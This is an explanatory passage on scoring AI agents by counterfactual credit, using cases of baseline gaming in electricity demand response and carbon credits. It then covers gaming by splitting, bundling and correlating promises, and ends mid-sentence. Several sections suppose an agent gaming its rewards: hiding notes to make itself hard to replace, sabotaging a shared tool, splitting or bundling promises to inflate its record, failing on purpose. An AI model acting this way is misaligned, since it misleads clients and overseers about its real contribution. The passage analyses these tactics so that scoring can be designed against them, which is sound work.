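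## Credit for what would not have happened anyway: electricity cuts and carbon credits

A lottery can show how well an agent does on tasks it did not choose, but not whether its work made any difference. If a neighbour was going to mend the roof on Friday anyway, an agent that promises to mend it by Friday, and does, keeps its promise and adds almost nothing. Counterfactual credit deals with this by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the agent's promise or action:

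credit = value of the result − value of the baseline

Suppose that without the agent, tasks A, B and C would still have been done with probabilities of 0.90, 0.30 and 0.05.

| Task | Worth if done | Chance with the agent | Chance without it | Credit if kept | Credit if broken | Expected credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0.08 |
| B | 5 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 3.50 | −1.50 | 2.50 |
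| C | 20 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 19.00 | −1.00 | 9.00 |

If V is the task's worth, p the chance of success with the agent and b the chance without it, the expected credit is V(p − b). When an agent promises something that is bound to happen, p and b are both 1, so it earns nothing however many such promises it keeps. The weaker agent from the first example, which succeeds at A 90 percent of the time and at C 5 percent, also earns nothing on either task, because it does no better than whoever would have done the work otherwise.

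Unlike a difficulty weight, counterfactual credit depends on how much better the outcome is than it would have been without the agent. An agent earns little for a hard repair that another engineer was about to finish, but it can earn a lot for an easy phone call that nobody else would have made if the call prevents a flood. A Latin limerick that few agents can write earns only what it is worth to someone.

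If the agent can't change the baseline, a mistake in it doesn't weaken the incentive to work, because the client subtracts the same amount whether or not the agent tries. But a mistake can still affect which task the agent picks. If the client wrongly thinks A had only a 50 percent chance of getting done anyway, the credit for A rises from 0.08 to 0.48. An agent that can change the baseline is a bigger danger.

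### Paying for electricity that nobody used

Power grids have paid customers for counterfactual results for decades. When demand is high, it can be cheaper to pay a factory to use less electricity than to run another power station. But no meter can record electricity that a factory didn't use, so the grid operator estimates what it would have used and pays for the difference:

payment = price × (baseline use − actual use)

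The baseline usually comes from the customer's own recent use. In 2007, New England's grid operator, ISO New England, set a new customer's baseline at its average draw from the grid between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. on its first five business days in the programme. The operator then updated the average with new data, leaving out any day on which it had accepted the customer's offer to cut its use. This kept real cuts from lowering the customer's baseline, but it also meant that a customer whose offers were accepted every day would keep its first baseline indefinitely.

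The paper mill in Rumford, Maine, used about 95 megawatts (MW) and generated nearly all of it on site. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees US wholesale electricity markets, describes the case in its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013). Following a consultant's plan, the mill turned its generator down by 30 to 40 MW during the five baseline days in July 2007 and bought the missing power from the grid, at a cost of about $120,000. Its draw from the grid jumped to between 30 and 45 MW just before 7 each morning and fell to between 5 and 10 MW just after 6 each evening.

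The mill then went back to running its generator normally. Every working day until early February 2008, it offered to cut its electricity use at the lowest price the rules allowed, $50 per megawatt-hour (MWh). Market prices were nearly always higher, so ISO New England accepted nearly every offer and the baseline hardly changed. The operator paid $3.34 million for cuts that never took place. The mill received $2.84 million of this, and the consultant's firm and the company that had enrolled the mill shared the rest. The mill's senior managers had repeatedly asked whether the plan was legitimate, and the consultant had assured them that it was.

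In the 2013 settlement, the mill accepted these facts without admitting fraud. It agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return the $2.84 million, but it was bankrupt, so FERC accepted $3.04 million in total, which reduced the penalty to $200,000. The consultant, Richard Silkman, and his firm did not settle until November 2020. FERC lists penalties of $600,000 for Silkman and $708,159 for the firm, which also had to return $166,841.

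A smaller mill in Lincoln, Maine, did much the same that summer. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) for that mill, it turned its generator down by 3 MW shortly before 7 a.m. on each baseline day and back up just after 6 p.m. The extra power cost about $10,000. ISO New England paid out $445,901, of which the mill received $379,016. FERC ordered the mill to repay that sum and pay a $5 million penalty, but it refused. By the time they settled in 2016, the mill was selling off its assets. FERC became one of its creditors, and the penalty ranked behind other debts.

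ISO New England stopped the scheme itself much sooner. In February 2008, it tied the minimum offer to fuel prices, which raised it from $50 to $121 over one weekend. Offers at the new minimum succeeded less often, so baselines began to follow actual use again. The change also prevented honest customers from offering cuts for less than the new minimum.

### The lights at Camden Yards

PJM, which runs the grid from the mid-Atlantic coast to Illinois, let companies choose among several baselines in its emergency programme. One compared a customer's electricity use during an emergency with its use in the hours before and after. On 24 September 2010, just after PJM announced an emergency that would begin in two hours, people in Baltimore saw the lights on at Camden Yards, the Orioles' baseball stadium, although there was no home game that day.

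The stadium belonged to a Maryland state body that had joined the programme through a company called Enerwise. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) for Enerwise, stadium staff testified that the company had told them to "turn on everything" they could before such events. They did so before a test in August 2009, running lights and air handlers until 15 minutes before the start. They did so again before all three emergencies in 2010, adding to demand on the grid as each one approached.

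The lights earned nobody extra money. In the 2009 test, Enerwise's customers in the area had exceeded their combined commitment even without the lights. In 2010, PJM noticed the odd readings and used another baseline, under which the stadium still met its commitment of 4.3 MW. Enerwise paid a $780,000 penalty and agreed to spend $500,000 on better meters and controls, without admitting a violation. It also gave up $20,726 in profits, but those came from a backup generator that Enerwise had registered despite knowing it was unreliable.

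### Why a baseline from one's own past invites this

Suppose the baseline is the average of n days and the customer then gets paid on m days. One extra unit of electricity on a baseline day raises the baseline by 1/n on each paid day. If the price is P per unit and the extra unit costs the customer c, wasting it is profitable when

P × m ÷ n > c

In New England, n was 5 and m was about 130, so each wasted MWh produced about 26 MWh of imaginary cuts. Each wasted MWh cost Lincoln about $60 but was worth $1,300 to the mill and its partners, even at the minimum price of $50 per MWh of cuts. Under PJM's baseline, wasting one unit in the two hours before an emergency could add half a unit to each of the next six hours, or three units in all.

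A longer average and fewer paid days reduce the incentive to waste electricity. With a ten-day average and one paid day, a wasted unit yields only a tenth of a unit of credit, so wasting it doesn't pay at ordinary prices. But if the price reaches $1,000 per MWh in an emergency, that tenth is worth $100, again more than the $60 the wasted unit costs. The customer would have to guess when the emergency was coming, but a forecast of hot weather is often enough.

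The same baseline penalizes real savings. When a factory installs efficient motors, its baseline falls within weeks, much as Soviet planners raised the targets of factories that did well. Customers can also exploit the baseline without wasting electricity. If a factory's use varies around its baseline with a standard deviation of 10 MW, and it offers cuts only for days when it already knows its use will be low, it gets credit for an average of about 8 MW on half of all days. A scheduled maintenance shutdown earns even more credit. The factory is selecting favorable days in the same way that an agent selects easy tasks.

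### Refrigerators that were selling anyway

A seller can also claim credit for other people's actions. PJM paid companies for projects that reduced electricity use through efficient equipment, and measured the reduction against building codes and appliance standards. Someone who buys an efficient refrigerator uses less electricity than if they had bought one that only met the standard, but the company claiming the credit may have had nothing to do with the purchase.

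In April 2026, FERC ruled that American Efficient, a North Carolina company, had collected about $500 million from PJM in this way over 11 years. The company paid shops and manufacturers for their sales data, then claimed the savings from more than a billion items. It paid Home Depot 15 cents when the store sold a $10,619 refrigerator. In some years, about a third of the capacity American Efficient sold in one market came from sales made before it had any agreement with the seller. Those purchases could not have depended on its payments, so they should have earned no credit.

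FERC held that the rules required "additionality", meaning reductions that would not have happened otherwise, and ordered American Efficient to pay a $722 million penalty and return about $410 million. Sorg (2026) reports in *Feds Fine Durham-Based Energy Efficiency Company $722 Million* that the company denies any wrongdoing and that FERC must prove its case from the beginning in federal court before it can collect. The company has since filed for bankruptcy (Sorg, 2026, *North Carolina Energy Company Accused of Fraud Files for Bankruptcy*).

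### Making waste gas to be paid for destroying it

Carbon credits apply the same idea to greenhouse gases. Under the Clean Development Mechanism of the Kyoto Protocol, a project in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that it prevented from being emitted relative to a baseline. Companies and governments in richer countries bought the credits to meet their emissions targets.

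HFC-23 is a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The mechanism counted one tonne of it as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. *Is the global carbon market working?* (Wara, 2007) estimated that the credits would be worth about €4.7 billion, while capturing and burning the gas would cost about €100 million. Plants could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant.

A plant's baseline was the HFC-23 it would have released, which depended on how much of the gas it made. Suppose a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and its HFC-23 waste amounts to 1.5 percent of that output. Destroying the waste earns 1.755 million credits. If the plant runs less carefully and the share rises to 3 percent, it earns twice as many. At €10 a credit, the extra 150 tonnes of waste are worth €17.55 million.

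The mechanism's designers had foreseen this. They admitted only existing plants, and capped the refrigerant output and the share of waste gas that counted towards credits. Plants could still profit by producing up to the caps. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it. Their refrigerant output also seemed to depend mainly on the crediting rules.

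Looser rules led to worse results. In *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) examined Russian projects under a related Kyoto scheme. Every project that destroyed HFC-23 or SF6, another powerful greenhouse gas, raised its production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once it could earn more credits by producing more.

Much of the destruction was still worthwhile, because plants in developing countries had generally been releasing the gas. The problem was that a plant earned far more for each tonne than it cost to destroy, and the plant controlled the baseline. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in its carbon market in 2013.

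### Forests that were not about to fall

Forest projects earn credits for preventing deforestation. Developers typically chose a reference region, projected its past rate of clearing forward for up to ten years, and claimed credits for the difference between that forecast and the actual clearing in the project area. They couldn't easily change a region's past clearing, but they had some freedom to choose the region and the forecasting method, and a higher forecast earned more credits.

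*Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) tested the forecasts by studying 26 projects in six countries. For each project, the researchers combined other forest areas into a weighted average that resembled the project area before the project began, including in its rate of clearing. They used later deforestation in that average as the baseline. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than they claimed. The 18 projects with enough published data had expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020. The researchers could match only 5.4 million of these, about 6 percent, to real reductions.

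Verra, the organization that certifies most such projects, had already objected to this method when newspapers reported earlier results in January 2023. It said that such comparisons overlook local causes of deforestation, such as a new road or a nearby settlement, and so badly misjudge what a project achieved. In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) argued that West and colleagues had used unsuitable satellite data, matched projects with areas that were too different, and made calculation errors that biased the results against the projects. Some of them worked for Space Intelligence, a company that supplies forest maps to carbon projects.

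The objections matter most for individual projects, where one bad match can reverse the result. *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects at reducing deforestation and degradation in the moist tropics* (Guizar-Coutiño, Jones and colleagues, 2022) is more favourable to the projects as a group. It compared 40 projects with matched patches of forest and found 47 percent less deforestation in the project areas over the first five years (95 percent interval, 24 to 68 percent).

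A project can protect forest and still claim far too much credit. Suppose matched areas lose 450 hectares of forest a year and the project area loses 47 percent less, or about 240. The project has saved about 210 hectares. If its developer had forecast a loss of 1,000 hectares without the project, it would receive credit for 760, and almost three-quarters of that credit would be for forest that would have survived anyway.

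### Difference rewards

Researchers who train groups of learning agents have a formula for counterfactual credit. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal payoff functions for members of collectives*, study how to reward each agent so that the group does well. Write z for what all the agents do and G(z) for the value of the result to the group. The difference reward for agent i is

D = G(z) − G(z without agent i)

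Agent i's choice affects the first term. If that choice can't affect the second term, any change in it that raises D by one point also raises G by one point, so an agent that pursues its own reward does what is best for the group, given what the others do.

Suppose three agents, each as good as the stronger agent in the first example, can attempt one task each, and nobody else will do the tasks. Attempts succeed or fail independently, and a second success at the same task adds nothing. If each agent gets credit for its own successes, all three choose C, where each has an expected credit of 10. The chance that at least one succeeds is 0.875, so the group produces 17.5 on average. With difference rewards, the third agent would get credit for the 2.5 it adds to the group's expected result on C, or the 4 it adds on B. It chooses B, and the group produces 19 on average.

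Rewarding every agent with the group total, G, would also align them, but they would learn slowly. If 100 agents work on separate tasks like C, the total has a standard deviation of 100, compared with 10 for one agent's task. An agent judged by the total would need about 100 times as many rounds as one judged by its own task to see the effect of its choices equally clearly. The difference reward avoids this by subtracting the other 99 results, which don't depend on the agent.

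Difference rewards do not add up to the value of the work. If two agents are each certain to finish the same job, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero. This correctly shows that one of them is unnecessary, but a market that paid only these rewards would pay a reliable backup nothing for standing by.

The alignment fails when the agent can influence what would happen without it. Suppose an agent working on C can leave clear notes that would give another agent a 40 percent chance of finishing the job. Without notes, that chance is 5 percent. The first agent's expected credit is 20 × (0.50 − 0.40) = 2 if it leaves notes and 9 if it doesn't. The user would want the notes in case the agent becomes unavailable, but the agent gains 7 points by making itself hard to replace. It could even gain from sabotage. Damaging a shared tool that only it knows how to work around might lower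 G(z) by 1 and the second term by 8, which would also raise its reward by 7.

The chemical plants created the problem they were paid to solve. The paper mills did something similar when they made their normal electricity use look higher than it was, so that their supposed cuts would look larger.

Training can avoid this difficulty in a way that payment can't. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018) estimate how good the outcome would have been on average across the actions one agent could have taken, with the other agents' actions unchanged. They subtract this estimate when deciding whether to make the agent's latest action more likely. The estimate doesn't depend on which action the agent took, so subtracting it reduces noise without changing what the agent learns to aim for. An earlier action that lowered the estimate gets no credit for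 doing so, because the method judges that action by the group's later results. If a platform instead paid the difference at every step, an agent that maximized its total pay could earn more by lowering later estimates.

### Baselines from other parties

One fix is to set each participant's baseline using data from others. Rumford would have earned nothing from its week of purchases if the operator had compared it with similar mills on the same days. For HFC-23, Schneider proposed a strict benchmark in place of each plant's own waste rate, and in 2011 the mechanism's board cut the share of waste gas that could earn credits to 1 percent. Under VM0048, Verra's 2023 method for forest projects, developers no longer make the forecast. Verra supplies deforestation data for a whole region and divides the expected loss among projects according to risk.

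The drawback is that no participant is exactly like the comparison group. Suppose the baseline for every factory of a certain type is 100 units, but factories normally use between 80 and 120. One that uses 80 can join and be paid for 20 units without cutting anything. One that uses 120 must cut 20 before it earns anything, so it stays out even if it could cut cheaply. The programme then pays mostly for differences in usage that already existed.

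Participants must also be unable to influence the comparison group. If a project drives loggers out of its own forest and they clear 50 hectares of the comparison forest instead, the difference between the two forests grows by 100 hectares, so the project appears to have saved 100 hectares when it has saved none. An AI agent's owner could similarly make the agent look better by adding weak copies of it to a reference pool.

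### Randomised holdouts

A programme can also withhold its payments or services from a random group and use that group's results as the baseline. Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues (2017) did this in *Cash for carbon*, a study of 121 Ugandan villages. In 60 of them, chosen at random, the programme offered landowners annual payments to leave their trees standing. Over two years, tree cover fell by 4.2 percent in those villages and by 9.1 percent in the others. The difference of 4.9 percentage points is the programme's effect, and nobody had to predict how much forest would have disappeared without the payments.

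The lottery must be between customers rather than between days. If ISO New England had rejected Rumford's offers on a random tenth of days and used those days as the baseline, the mill could have raised the baseline by turning its generator down on each of them. With 13 rejected days and 117 paid ones, each wasted MWh would still have produced 9 MWh of credit. In a lottery between customers, the losers are never paid, so they have no reason to waste power unless they are helping a customer who is paid.

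For AI agents, a client could post 1,000 jobs like B and withhold a random 100 from the agent. If 30 of those get done anyway, the baseline is 30 percent, give or take 9 points, and the agent's average credit is about 2.5, give or take 0.45. The client loses about 250 units of value by withholding these jobs, and would lose about 900 by withholding 100 jobs like C. Because the baseline is an average, the client still doesn't know whether a particular job would have been done anyway, and an agent that can predict this may still choose the jobs most likely to be done without it.

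The agent's past actions can also affect the results of a holdout. If the agent has hidden its notes or damaged the shared tool, the held-out jobs will go badly and its credit will rise. The client would need to compare the held-out jobs with jobs at a site where the agent has never worked.

### Baselines fixed in advance

Customers can't inflate a baseline that became final before they knew it would matter. ISO New England could have used Rumford's meter readings from the previous summer, when the mill had no reason to turn its generator down. But a factory that has closed a production line since its readings were taken would get paid for the closure, and a new factory has no past readings.

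PJM used to credit households whose meters did not record hourly use with a fixed saving calculated from historical data. FERC (2026) recounts that PJM replaced this with current readings from a representative sample of meters, because sampling was more accurate. Forest forecasts that run for ten years can also go out of date. If a government starts enforcing its logging laws in the second year, every project in the country appears to succeed.

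A customer can instead buy its baseline. Chao (2011), in *Demand response in wholesale electricity markets*, recommends a contract under which the customer pays for a fixed amount of electricity in advance and can sell back what it doesn't use. To claim a baseline of 30 MW for six months of working days, Rumford would have had to buy about 43,000 MWh, for $3.2 million at $75 per MWh. Selling the power back at the same average price would have left the mill no better off. Under this contract, nobody has to estimate what the mill would have used. But the customer must tie up money and risk a fall in prices, which small customers may not want to do.

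A client hiring an agent could set the baseline by writing down, before any agent sees the job, how likely it is to get done otherwise. The agent then couldn't influence the figure, but a client who pays by counterfactual credit could save money by overstating it. On task C, raising the stated baseline from 0.05 to 0.40 would cut the agent's expected credit from 9 to 2. A binding quote from another contractor, obtained before the client posts the job, would be harder to dispute, but the client would have to spend time or money getting one for every job.

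## Splitting, bundling and correlating promises

Difficulty weights, self-forecasts and baselines all apply to one promise at a time. An agent that words its own promises also decides where one ends and the next begins, and it can use that freedom to raise its score without doing better work.

### One task, ten promises

Suppose the stronger agent from the first example splits task C into ten equally hard steps that succeed or fail independently. It completes C half the time, so each step has a 0.933 chance of success (0.933^10 ≈ 0.5). The agent promises each step separately and attempts all ten, even if one fails. Only the completed task is worth anything to the user, so the expected worth is still 10.

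| Score | One promise of C | Ten promises, average | Ten promises, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfilment rate | 50% | 93% | – |
| +1 if kept, −1 if broken | 0 | 0.87 | 8.66 |
| Brier penalty (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Log score (higher is better) | −0.69 | −0.25 | −2.46 |
| Success minus Brier penalty | 0.25 | 0.87 | 8.71 |

The fulfilment rate rises from 50 to 93 percent. Even when the task fails and the user gets nothing, the agent keeps an average of 8.7 of its ten promises. If the agent gives up after the first failure and the platform counts the remaining steps as broken promises, the expected rate is 70 percent. If the platform ignores those steps, the rate over many tasks is again 93 percent.

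Real tasks rarely divide so evenly. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) treats a long task as a chain of equal, independent subtasks that must all succeed. Ord has since concluded that an agent's risk of failure probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) replies that the data Ord used can't distinguish falling risk within a task from differences between tasks.

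If the risk does come early, a better trick is for the agent to try the first step before promising anything, and to promise each of the other nine only if the first works. Suppose the first step succeeds 60 percent of the time and the other nine together succeed 83 percent of the time. The agent will keep 98 percent of its promises but still complete only half the tasks.

### Why averages and sums pull in opposite directions

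Splitting cuts the average Brier penalty to a quarter but multiplies the total by two and a half. The average falls whenever the agent replaces an uncertain promise with several nearly certain ones, but the total grows because each extra promise adds a little uncertainty. An agent minimizing its average penalty will therefore split its tasks, while one minimizing its total will bundle them or promise nothing.

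To keep agents from staying silent, a platform might add a fixed bonus for each promise. If the bonus is b and each of n steps succeeds with probability s, an honest agent expects

n × (b − s(1 − s))

With a bonus of 0.05, one promise of C earns −0.20 and ten steps earn −0.12, so the agent scores higher by splitting. With a smaller bonus, it has to split C into more steps to gain, but it still can, because the total bonus grows without limit while the total penalty for equal steps stays below 0.70. At a bonus of 0.01, a hundred steps earn 0.31 and the whole task earns −0.24. A reward for each success has the same effect, as the last row of the table shows.

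Difficulty weights don't prevent splitting either. If the reference pool completes C 20 percent of the time, it completes each of the ten steps about 85 percent of the time. If credit is one divided by the pass rate, the agent's expected credit is 2.50 for the whole task and 10.96 for the ten steps. The negative logarithm of the pass rate is a better weight because the credits for the steps add up to the credit for the task, 1.61. But splitting still earns partial credit when the task fails, so the expected credit is 1.50 for the steps and 0.80 for the whole task.

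### The chain rule of the log score

The chance that two steps both succeed is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Logarithms turn this product into a sum:

ln P(A and B) = ln P(A) + ln P(B given A)

Under the logarithmic score, an agent gets the same total whether it forecasts two steps jointly or separately, as long as its forecast for the second step is conditional on the first. Suppose it gives the first step a 0.8 chance of success, and the second 0.9 if the first succeeds and 0.3 if it fails. When both succeed, the two forecasts score ln 0.8 + ln 0.9, or −0.33. A joint forecast, with a probability for each of the four combinations of success and failure, would give 0.72 to a double success and score ln 0.72, which is also −0.33. The scores match for the other three combinations too. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction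 Training*, points out this property for independent events, and conditional forecasts extend it to steps that affect one another. The Brier score lacks this property. On Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, the penalty for the double success is 0.100 as two forecasts and 0.108 as one.

This doesn't make the log score neutral between ten promises and a single promise of C. The single promise is recorded only as kept or broken, so a broken one doesn't show which steps failed. If all ten steps succeed, both versions score −0.69. If exactly one step fails, the single promise still scores −0.69, but the ten forecasts score −3.33. On average, the agent scores −2.46 with the ten forecasts and −0.69 with the single promise, so it scores higher when it gives the client less information.

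A platform can remove this penalty for detail by subtracting the log score of a reference forecast. Suppose that forecast comes from a stranger who knows only the public record and gives each of ten steps a 0.90 chance of success and the whole task 0.35. An honest agent that knows the true chances then expects to beat the stranger by 0.048 if it makes one promise for the whole task, and by 0.068 if it makes one for each step. If it knows no more than the stranger, it gains nothing however finely it splits the task. But an agent could gain by failing on purpose where the stranger expects success, as it could under ForecastBench's adjustment.

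The same idea partly solves the problem with averaging predictions, which is that a worker could submit dozens just before finishing. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a rule that instead pays forecasters for how much each new forecast improves on the one before. The payments add up to the last forecast's score minus the first one's, so dozens of late updates earn no more than a single one. A lone forecaster still has no reason to report early, but competition could create one, because a rival might report the improvement first.

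Hanson also proves that only the logarithmic rule lets someone bet on one event given a second without changing the estimated chance of the second. Someone who knows a lot about step two can therefore bet on it, assuming step one succeeds, without changing the forecast for step one.

### When workers split their predictions

Bacon and colleagues, who designed scores for IBM's Blue Sheets, also studied a worker who can have two subtasks scored together or separately. They prove that if the score is never negative and never rewards delay, she always does best to separate independent subtasks. Under the version of the score worked through earlier, a six-hour task earns an average of 116 points, but splitting it into two three-hour halves earns an average of 149 for each, or 298 in total.

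Bacon and colleagues consider this a bad result. When subtasks are independent, knowing how long one took doesn't help predict the next, so the company pays for an extra prediction without getting a more accurate one. Splitting helps when the times are related, because the worker can use the first time to improve her second prediction.

A score that can go negative allows the company to pay for the useful predictions only. Suppose the worker gets g fixed points for each prediction, loses k points for each hour she takes, and gets the usual terms for accuracy:

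score = g − kx′ + 2x′x̂ − x̂²

As before, x̂ is the predicted time and x′ the actual time, and k is large enough to discourage delay. Each subtask takes a hours with probability q and a longer time, b hours, otherwise. With probability r, the second takes exactly as long as the first, and otherwise its time is an independent draw. This makes r the correlation between the two times. If the subtasks average μ₁ and μ₂ hours, splitting changes the worker's expected score by

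g − 2μ₁μ₂ + r²q(1 − q)(b − a)²

She gains the extra fixed points, loses 2μ₁μ₂ because the score squares the predicted time, and gains the last term from what she learns. She therefore splits only if r is at least

r* = √((2μ₁μ₂ − g) ÷ (q(1 − q)(b − a)²))

For example, suppose each subtask has a 75% chance of taking one hour and otherwise takes five, for an average of two hours. With g at 7.25, the threshold is 0.5. If g is 8 or more, she splits even independent subtasks. If g is below 5, she never splits, even when she could predict the second subtask's time exactly from the first's. The company can separate useful predictions from useless ones only if g is between 5 and 8, and it has to know roughly how long the work takes to find that range.

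Bacon and colleagues keep negative scores from encouraging workers to linger by adding a catch-up bonus for finishing the whole task. The bonus is large enough to offset the lowest possible score, and it is the same however many predictions the worker makes, so it doesn't encourage splitting the task. But the company has to be able to tell a finished task from a finished subtask.

They then simulated a task with three subtasks, each taking 0.5 or 1 unit of time. The worker could choose among six policies, from a single prediction to three, and some policies depended on how long the first subtask took. They ran each setting at least 10,000 times. As the subtask times became more closely related, the best policy went from making two predictions to making 2.5 on average. Raising the fixed points per prediction moved the best policy from one prediction to three, but it also raised the average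 score the company had to award. The simulation confirms the algebra for one simple task, but it doesn't show whether real workers would find the best policy.

### Bundling a likely failure

An agent can also combine promises to hide failures. Suppose it has 95 jobs it is certain to finish and five with a 50 percent chance each. If it promises all 100 separately, it expects to keep 97.5 percent of them. If it puts the five doubtful jobs into one promise, it will almost certainly break that promise, but this counts as only one failure, so its expected fulfilment rate rises to 99 percent.

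All-or-nothing grading allows this because five failures count as one. Partial credit avoids that, but it can hide a single important failure. Suppose an agent promises to move a shop's website, a job with 20 parts, and finishes everything except the payment page. If each part counts equally, the agent scores 95 percent even though the shop can't sell anything online.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, chose all-or-nothing grading for Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 office jobs such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. An attempt passes only if it meets every check. The checks cover both missing and unwanted changes, so an agent that refunds the right order but also alters another customer's account fails. This grading suits jobs where one mistake can spoil the result. Partial credit better describes the result of a job like clearing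 leaves from 20 gardens, where 19 clean gardens are worth nearly as much as 20.

An agent can also pool its risks by promising a minimum. If it has 20 independent jobs and a 90 percent chance of finishing each, it can promise to finish at least 16 and keep that promise 96 percent of the time. This may suit a client whose 20 jobs are interchangeable, but it doesn't help one who needs to know whether a particular job will get done.

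### Promises that stand or fall together

That 96 percent depends on the jobs being independent. An agent that makes 20 promises, each with a 90 percent chance of being kept, will keep 18 on average, however the promises are related. Its chance of keeping all 20 is only 12 percent if they are independent, but if they all depend on one delivery of parts, it has a 90 percent chance of keeping all 20 and a 10 percent chance of keeping none.

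A perfect record is therefore much weaker evidence when promises are correlated. An agent with a 90 percent chance of keeping each of 20 independent promises is about 3,300 times as likely to keep them all as an agent with a 60 percent chance. If the promises are always either all kept or all broken, the first agent is only 1.5 times as likely to keep them all.

Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size. If n promises have the same chance of success and every pair has a correlation of ρ, then

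effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation ρ of 0.5 between promises, twenty promises provide about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones. A thousand would provide about as much as two, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. For a 90 percent fulfilment rate over 20 promises, the standard error is about 22 percentage points, compared with about 7 if the promises were independent.

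Even weak correlations matter when the groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that test prompts in groups of 25, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, provide 29 percent as much evidence as the same number of independent prompts. It also warns that putting an effective number into formulas for independent trials gives only an approximation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends estimating the error directly from how much results in the same group vary together, which doesn't require assuming a value for ρ. This method counts a perfectly correlated group as a single observation.

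Correcting for correlation can leave a ranking without statistical support. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and questions on the same rule have a correlation of about 0.90. Its effective sample size is therefore only about 130. For a model that answers 75 percent correctly, the correction increases the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 points. When each rule was counted once, none of the four closest comparisons among the top models was statistically significant.

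### Keeping the lucky agent

Correlation also helps an operator who runs many agents and shows clients only the best one. Suppose an operator starts four agents that make 20 promises each. All of an agent's promises depend on a single event with a 50 percent chance, and the event is different for each agent. The chance that at least one agent keeps all 20 promises is 94 percent. If all the promises were independent, the operator would need about a million agents to expect one perfect record.

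The Thinkingbox results show how much selective reporting can inflate a model's score. Li, Ko and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on every task. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 52 percent of single attempts. It completed 89 percent of tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 11 percent every time. An operator who ran 20 copies of it on each task and published only a successful attempt wherever there was one could report 89 percent. That is higher than either figure for Claude Opus 5, the better model, which succeeded on 66.5 percent of single attempts and completed 47.5 percent of tasks every time.

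Copies of one model often fail together, so an operator gains less by selecting the lucky ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of about 0.70 between the errors of agents running the same small model on quiz questions. By the formula above, ten such agents count as 1.4 independent forecasters, and using 40 hardly helped. Ten agents running a mix of models counted as about 2.2.

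In the earlier example of 20 copies that each succeed at 70 percent of 50 tasks, the best copy typically reached 82 percent. If all the copies did the same tasks and their results had a correlation of 0.70, the best copy would typically reach only about 77 percent. The operator can undo this drop by giving each copy different tasks.

When a client compares agents, good records from ten of them may mostly repeat the same evidence for trusting a model. Choosing agents from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some of these questions may have been in the models' training data, which could affect the figures. Forecasting errors may also be more correlated than failures at practical jobs, where agents use different tools.

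### Units that the user sets

The simplest defence against splitting is to let the user define the task. If the user posts C as one job, the agent can still plan it in ten steps, but it gets only one entry in its record. The user can also require separate promises for doubtful parts, so the agent can't hide them in a bundle.

Language model researchers have a similar problem with units. A model reads text in pieces called tokens and is commonly scored by its average log penalty per token. Cutting the text into smaller tokens makes each one easier to predict. *Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (2026) tested a new way of cutting text that lowered perplexity, the exponential of the average penalty, by 13 percent but produced about 1.5 percent more tokens. Measured per character of the original text, the improvement was only 1 percent.

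Dividing the penalty by the number of characters or bytes uses a unit that doesn't depend on the model, but it doesn't make the comparison fully neutral. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) tested untrained models that gave every token the same probability. The penalty per byte still depended on the vocabulary, because the vocabulary affects how the text is split. On English web text, the penalty was lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens.

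User-defined jobs also have weaknesses. An accomplice can post ten trivial jobs where an honest client would post one. An honest client may also want to pay for a long project in stages, and a platform that accepts stages needs a way to add them up.

### Weighting the parts by value

Value weights do this, as price weights did for eBay sales, if the parts' values add up to the value of the whole. But if each of C's ten steps has a value of 2, the agent expects 18.7 points from the steps and only 10 from a single promise, because it earns points for steps of tasks that later fail. That is fair for the gardens, where each part is useful on its own, but not for a bridge, which is useless until it reaches the far bank.

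For a task like the bridge, the platform could credit each step with the change it makes to the whole task's expected value, using the reference pool's chances of success. The pool completes C 20 percent of the time, so the task starts with an expected value of 4. Success at the first step raises this to 4.7 and earns 0.7 points. Failure at any step lowers the expected value to zero, so the agent loses points equal to the value just before that step. The credits add up to 16 if the agent finishes the task and −4 if it doesn't, the same as for a single promise. This works only if someone other than the agent sets the task's value and the chances.

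### Grouping related promises

A platform can also reduce the weight of promises that are likely to succeed or fail together. Metaculus proposed this in 2024 for its contest between bots and people. Each question in a group of N logically related questions gets a weight of

log₂(N + 1) ÷ (N + 1)

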